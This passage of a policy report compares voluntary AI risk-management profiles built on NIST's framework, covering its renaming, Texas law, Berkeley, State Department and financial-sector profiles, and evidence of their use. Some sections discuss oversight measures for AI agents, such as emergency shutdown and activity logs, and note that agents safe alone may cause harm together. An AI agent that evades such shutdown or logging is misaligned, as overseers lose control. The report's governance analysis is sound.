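NIST began to comply within a day. By 30 September, its Information Technology Laboratory had an "SI Program", and NIST wrote on the programme's page that it was updating its communications. That page still gave a contact address for the "NIST AI RMF Team". The menu of *Super intelligence* (2017), NIST's renamed topic page on AI, also still listed the "AI Risk Management Framework" and the concept note under their old names.

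New publications better indicate what may happen to the revised version. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft on attacks against machine learning as an "SI Report" numbered SP 2400-102. NIST had published earlier editions as AI 100-2, in the same "NIST AI" series as the AI RMF. The revised framework could easily get a new title and number too. Usage across the government remains mixed, according to Giella's (2026) December article for Newsweek, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

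### A legal defence in Texas

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, refers to the Generative AI Profile. A profile's title and version matter more once a law refers to it. Among other things, the act prohibits developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage people to harm themselves. The state's attorney general enforces it.

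The act gives a defence to a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with the most recent version of the Generative AI Profile, or with another nationally or internationally recognised framework for managing AI risk. The profile is still voluntary in Texas, but a company that follows neither the profile nor a recognised alternative gives up a possible defence.

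It is hard to know what would count as substantial compliance with 212 suggestions. NIST wrote that not all of them apply to everyone, so a company can't reasonably be expected to carry out every one. The safest approach is probably to record, for each action, what the company did or why the action does not apply. That record would be close to a Current Profile, and it would be much more convincing if the company wrote it before the attorney general contacted it. A company whose system isn't generative, such as a conventional model for scoring loans, would do better to rely on the AI RMF itself as the recognised alternative.

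Because the act refers to the most recent version of the profile, NIST's revision also has an effect in Texas. If NIST removed the actions on bias, a company could comply with the new text without testing for bias, although the act would still prohibit intentional discrimination. A new name would raise a smaller problem, because the act identifies the profile by its full title, which contains the words "Artificial Intelligence" twice. If NIST replaced it with a "super intelligence" profile, a court might have to decide whether that was a new version of the same document. The court would probably decide that it was, but a careful company could meanwhile keep records of its compliance with both.

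## Which profiles have others written, and is there evidence that they help?

In a May 2025 flyer, NIST (2025) again invited outside authors to develop profiles, listing this first among three suggested actions. Four outside profiles show how differently people have responded. Two come from researchers at UC Berkeley, one from the US State Department and one from a coalition of financial companies.

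NIST's *Use Cases* page on the AIRC is for documented examples of the framework in practice in government, industry and academia, but NIST "does not validate or endorse" any organisation's approach. NIST reviews submissions, according to FedTech's *NIST's Newest Research Center Helping Agencies Better Understand AI Risks* (2023), but it doesn't seem to exclude criticism. In one account that NIST hosts, the City of San José writes that practitioners may find the framework "somewhat redundant and overwhelming".

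### Two profiles from UC Berkeley

The Berkeley researchers who objected to the phrase "intended purpose" in 2022 published their own profile a year later. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) is mainly for developers of the largest general-purpose models, which other companies build into their products. Version 1.1, from January 2025, appears to be the latest, although the researchers hoped to update the profile every year. They call it a target profile, a cross-sectoral profile and a community profile.

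Barrett and colleagues consider the whole Core at least partly relevant to these models, but they prioritise 11 subcategories, which they condense into nine steps and describe as minimum expectations. Under MANAGE 1.1, for instance, a developer should review the other eight steps before each major decision to build or release a model. Under GOVERN 2.1, an organisation should take responsibility for the risks it is best placed to assess and manage, so a developer can't leave everything to the companies that use its model.

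Barrett and colleagues' guidance on MANAGE 2.4 shows how much a profile can add. In the Core, the outcome is that an organisation can disengage or deactivate a system that doesn't behave as intended. A developer can't do this once people have downloaded a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because it can't switch off their copies. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that openness has great value, including for safety, but recommend that developers first offer restricted access and release the weights only if no substantial harm emerges over a "sufficient time period". Developers could still disagree about how long that is.

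The researchers define "should" as marking a recommendation, so nothing in the profile is binding, including its minimum expectations. Parts of the profile also went out of date quickly. Under GOVERN 1.1, the researchers point developers to the reporting requirements in Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked the same month version 1.1 of the profile came out.

Version 1.1 left AI agents for later. In February 2026, Madkour, Newman and colleagues at the same Berkeley centre published a separate 67-page profile for them, according to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026). The profile has six levels of autonomy, from level 0, where a human has direct control, to level 5, where the user only observes. For the two highest levels, the researchers want emergency shutdown, comprehensive activity logs and role-based permissions. They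 also want organisations to test agents together, because an agent that is safe alone may contribute to harm when it interacts with others.

PPC Land describes many of these measures as mandates, but a university research centre has no power to impose them. Some also have drawbacks; Madkour and colleagues acknowledge, for example, that comprehensive logs can amount to continuous surveillance of an agent's users.

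### Human rights at the State Department

The U.S. Department of State's *Risk Management Profile for Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2024) is for governments, companies and civil society groups in any sector. The department wanted to explain human rights to engineers who seldom deal with them, and to show human rights specialists how engineers manage risk. Its recommended actions refer to 31 of the Core's 72 subcategories, without ranking them.

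Many of the actions are Core outcomes with human rights added, but a few go further. Under Map, an organisation should demonstrate that AI suits the task better than alternatives with fewer risks to human rights, and it should consider alternatives that don't involve AI. Under MANAGE 4.1, it should set up offices that people can turn to if a system has harmed their rights.

The State Department's profile also changes how an organisation might rank its risks. It repeats MANAGE 1.2, which takes available resources into account, but adds a passage from the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. Under those guidelines, a company that can't address everything at once should start with the most severe and likely harms.

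The guidance was never binding. The State Department has moved the profile to an archive of pages from President Biden's term, with a notice that it no longer updates them. Archiving the profile did not withdraw it, and anyone can still use the text.

### A framework from the financial sector

The Cyber Risk Institute, a non-profit coalition of financial institutions and trade associations, wrote one of the cybersecurity profiles that Pascoe presented as examples in 2022. It has since led work on the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, with more than 100 financial institutions taking part. The US Treasury released the framework on 19 February 2026, according to *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Lowenstein.

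In NIST's terms, the framework is close to a use-case profile for a whole sector, although its title doesn't include the word "profile". The industry's coordinating council calls it "an operationalization" of NIST's framework, according to American Banker's *Treasury issues new AI risk tools for banks*.

KPMG's *Deconstructing the Cyber Risk Institute FS AI RMF* (2026) explains how the institute kept NIST's functions, categories and subcategories and added 230 control objectives beneath them: 81 under Govern, 47 under Map, 59 under Measure and 43 under Manage. A control objective is a policy, process or step for reducing a risk. Each comes with five example controls (1,150 in all) and examples of evidence that would show the controls were working.

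No company has to start with all of this. It first fills in a questionnaire on six subjects, such as the sensitivity of its data and its use of AI from other suppliers. The answers place it in one of four stages:

- Initial: AI plays no part in critical functions
- Minimal: the company uses AI only for low-risk tasks
- Evolving: AI influences some outcomes, in higher-risk applications
- Embedded: the company relies on AI throughout its business, including for autonomous decisions

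Of the 230 control objectives, 21 apply at the Initial stage and all apply at the Embedded stage. A small credit union that barely uses AI therefore gets a short list, whereas NIST lists 212 actions for generative AI without ranking them. Unlike the tiers that NIST dropped, the stages measure how much a company relies on AI, not how well it manages the risks.

The control objectives are less specific than their number suggests. Illinois Lawyer Now (2026) quotes two under MEASURE 2.10, on privacy. Under one, the organisation examines the privacy risks of its AI systems and documents the results, and under the other, it sets up procedures for tracking people's consent to the use of their data. Both are sensible, but neither sets a common limit on how much privacy risk a bank may accept.

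The framework is voluntary, but financial companies may feel some pressure to use it. Lowenstein points out that regulators examine these companies, and that state regulators look to such guidance to understand emerging best practice.

### One outcome, two instructions

MAP 1.1, which covers a system's purposes, uses, laws and settings, shows how far profiles can diverge. Barrett and colleagues turned it into an instruction to "identify reasonably foreseeable uses, misuses, and abuses" of a model. The U.S. Department of State wrote that the intended purpose "should be well-specified and finite".

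Suppose a benefits office wants a language model to check claims for missing documents. If it followed State's profile, it would write down that one purpose, exclude others and ask whether a simple checklist would work as well. The model's developer would use the Berkeley profile to consider what anyone might do with the model, including forging the documents. The two profiles are compatible as long as each organisation uses the one that suits its role. But State intended its profile for developers too, and a developer of a general-purpose model can't easily give the model a finite purpose. The developer would have to ignore that part of the guidance or apply it to each product separately.

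| Profile | Written for | Subcategories | Main additions | How prescriptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose AI, UC Berkeley, version 1.1, January 2025 | Developers of the largest models | All four functions, with priority for 11 subcategories | Nine minimum steps; staged release of model weights | Recommendations |
| AI agents, UC Berkeley, February 2026 | Developers, suppliers, buyers and users of agents | All four functions | Levels of autonomy; emergency shutdown; tests of several agents together | Recommendations, stricter for more autonomous agents |
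| Human rights, State Department, July 2024, now archived | Governments, companies and civil society | 31, unranked | Comparison with alternatives to AI; offices for redress | Non-binding examples |
| Financial services, Cyber Risk Institute, February 2026 | Financial companies and their suppliers | All four functions, with 21 to 230 control objectives | Stages of AI use; example controls and evidence | Voluntary, in a sector that regulators examine |

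A company might well need more than one of these. A bank that deploys AI agents could use the financial framework for its general controls and the Berkeley profile to decide when an agent needs an emergency shutdown. The bank would have to merge the two itself, although their shared subcategory numbers make that easier.

### Evidence that organisations use the framework

In its Roadmap, NIST promised to work with experts in programme evaluation on methods for judging how well the AI RMF works, and to use the results in revising it. The Roadmap has no date for this work and still describes it in the future tense. NIST also asked for case studies covering resources, timeframes and effectiveness.

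*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, a paper of August 2026, describes the AI RMF as "widely adopted". It also gives one legal reason for adopting the framework, which is that Colorado's original AI Act recognised it as a basis for a defence before the state replaced the law in 2026. But wide use of the AI RMF doesn't show that organisations use profiles, and a company that wants a legal defence may care more about its records than about its systems.

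San José's account is more informative because it includes numbers. The city, which has about 970,000 residents, compared its AI governance with all 72 subcategories, in effect writing a Current Profile without using that name. It graded itself from 1 (no action yet) to 4 (established and constantly improving), and averaged 2.8 for Map, 2.3 for both Govern and Manage, and 1.7 for Measure.

Through the exercise, San José found that it lacked a citywide AI policy, staff training, a formal way for users to give feedback, and thorough procedures for evaluating systems in use. It planned to draft the policy, train staff regularly and look for an outside partner to improve its evaluations. This is fairly good evidence that an organization can find useful improvements to make by comparing itself with the Core. However, the evidence comes from one city that graded itself once, and the account has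 no later scores to show whether the gaps closed.

Several of the city's complaints are also arguments for profiles. It scored low on Measure partly because some of the outcomes concern the technical development of AI models, and the city buys most of its systems. A profile for buyers could have marked those outcomes as the supplier's job. San José also thought that only a very mature programme could achieve MAP 5.1, which covers the likelihood and size of a system's impacts, whereas the Berkeley researchers treat it as a minimum. Both positions are reasonable, since a company that trains the largest models has far more technical staff for the work than a city government.

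San José found the process tedious and wrote that the difference between MEASURE 1.1 and MEASURE 2.2 was too subtle to matter. This is an odd pair to choose, because MEASURE 1.1 is about selecting ways to measure the most significant risks and MEASURE 2.2 is about evaluations with human subjects. The city may have meant a different pair, or its staff may have misread one of the two. If they misread one, a profile with a plain example for each subcategory would have saved them time.

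Workday, which sells human resources and finance software to more than 10,000 organisations, describes its own use of the framework in *Using the AI Risk Management Framework*. It matched its existing controls to the AI RMF's subcategories, set up an advisory board of senior executives and wrote a questionnaire for assessing AI tools that it buys. These steps changed how the company works, but Workday includes no measurements of its products before and after the changes. Workday also took part in every stage of the framework's development, and it has a commercial reason to describe the results favourably because it uses the framework to show customers how rigorous its governance is.

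Berkeley researchers Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2023) came closest to testing a profile written outside NIST. In *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems?*, they applied their guidance to GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Llama 2, which were already on the market. They rated how far each developer had fulfilled each step as high, medium or low, or as unclear if they found too little information.

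The test showed that outsiders can apply the guidance to real models, but the researchers acknowledged two limits. They relied on public information alone, so a developer that did careful work in private could get a worse rating than one that did less and published more. They also judged the models after release, whereas the profile is meant to influence decisions during development.

### Evidence that people come to less harm

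None of these accounts measures harm, so they don't show whether fewer people were hurt. San José graded its procedures, Workday listed its new ones, and the Berkeley researchers used their own guidance to rate developers. The accounts also don't show what a profile adds to the Core, because San José and Workday worked directly from the AI RMF.

Comparing the number of incidents before and after an organisation adopts a profile wouldn't show whether the profile helps either. San José planned to improve how it documents system errors. If it does, it will probably record more errors in the first year even if its systems become safer, because it will notice errors that it used to miss. An evaluator would need a measure that doesn't depend on how well the organisation spots its own errors. In hiring, for example, researchers could send matched fictitious applications to employers that use a profile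 and to similar employers that don't, and compare how the screening tools treat men and women. They would also need to account for careful employers probably being more willing to adopt a profile.

The financial framework could be a better test than most, because many companies will start with the same control objectives. It is less than a year old, so it is too early to expect results. The institutions that helped write it shouldn't count as users unless they have applied it.

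### Should a sector write its own profile?

The best argument for having a sector write its own profile is that its members know where general guidance fails. KPMG reports that many organisations believe they follow the AI RMF's principles, but discover gaps when they apply those principles to large language models. People who run AI in banks are well placed to find such gaps. They also know the existing rules. The financial framework draws on supervisors' established guidance for managing the risks of statistical models, so a bank can add AI to checks it already carries out.

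The Berkeley researchers, who are outsiders, also based their guidance partly on what companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind were already doing. This makes it easier to argue that the steps are feasible, but guidance drawn from current practice can end up endorsing that practice, even where it is too weak.

The worry about self-interest is more serious when the companies that must follow a profile also write it. In the financial framework, a company assesses its own stage, and a lower stage can mean 21 control objectives rather than 230, so companies have a considerable incentive to understate their use of AI. KPMG lists banks, credit unions, investment firms, insurers, trade associations and government agencies among the participants, but no consumer groups, so people who are wrongly refused a loan by a bank's AI system may have had little say in which controls the bank needs.

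The Cyber Risk Institute has recommended that the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, cite the institute's framework alongside NIST's in a report. The institute is right that companies need a way to turn high-level principles into daily controls, but if regulators come to rely on the framework, financial companies will have written much of the standard by which regulators judge them. KPMG also has an interest, since it contributed to the framework and sells help with applying it.

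None of this shows that the financial framework is lax. It adds a great deal of detail to the Core, and government agencies, including NIST, contributed to it. Outside authors also have weaknesses. They don't pay for the measures they recommend, and they may not know which ones work in practice. The Berkeley group tried to address this by collecting feedback from more than 100 people in industry, academia, civil society and government. It also argued that voluntary guidance is not enough and that developers of these models should face mandatory standards that regulators can enforce.

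Bank examiners could reduce the problem by checking whether a company has put itself in the right stage, but most employers face no regular examination of that kind. If an employers' association writes the hiring profile that NIST has wanted since 2022, it will therefore have even more reason to let job applicants' representatives help set the profile's terms.
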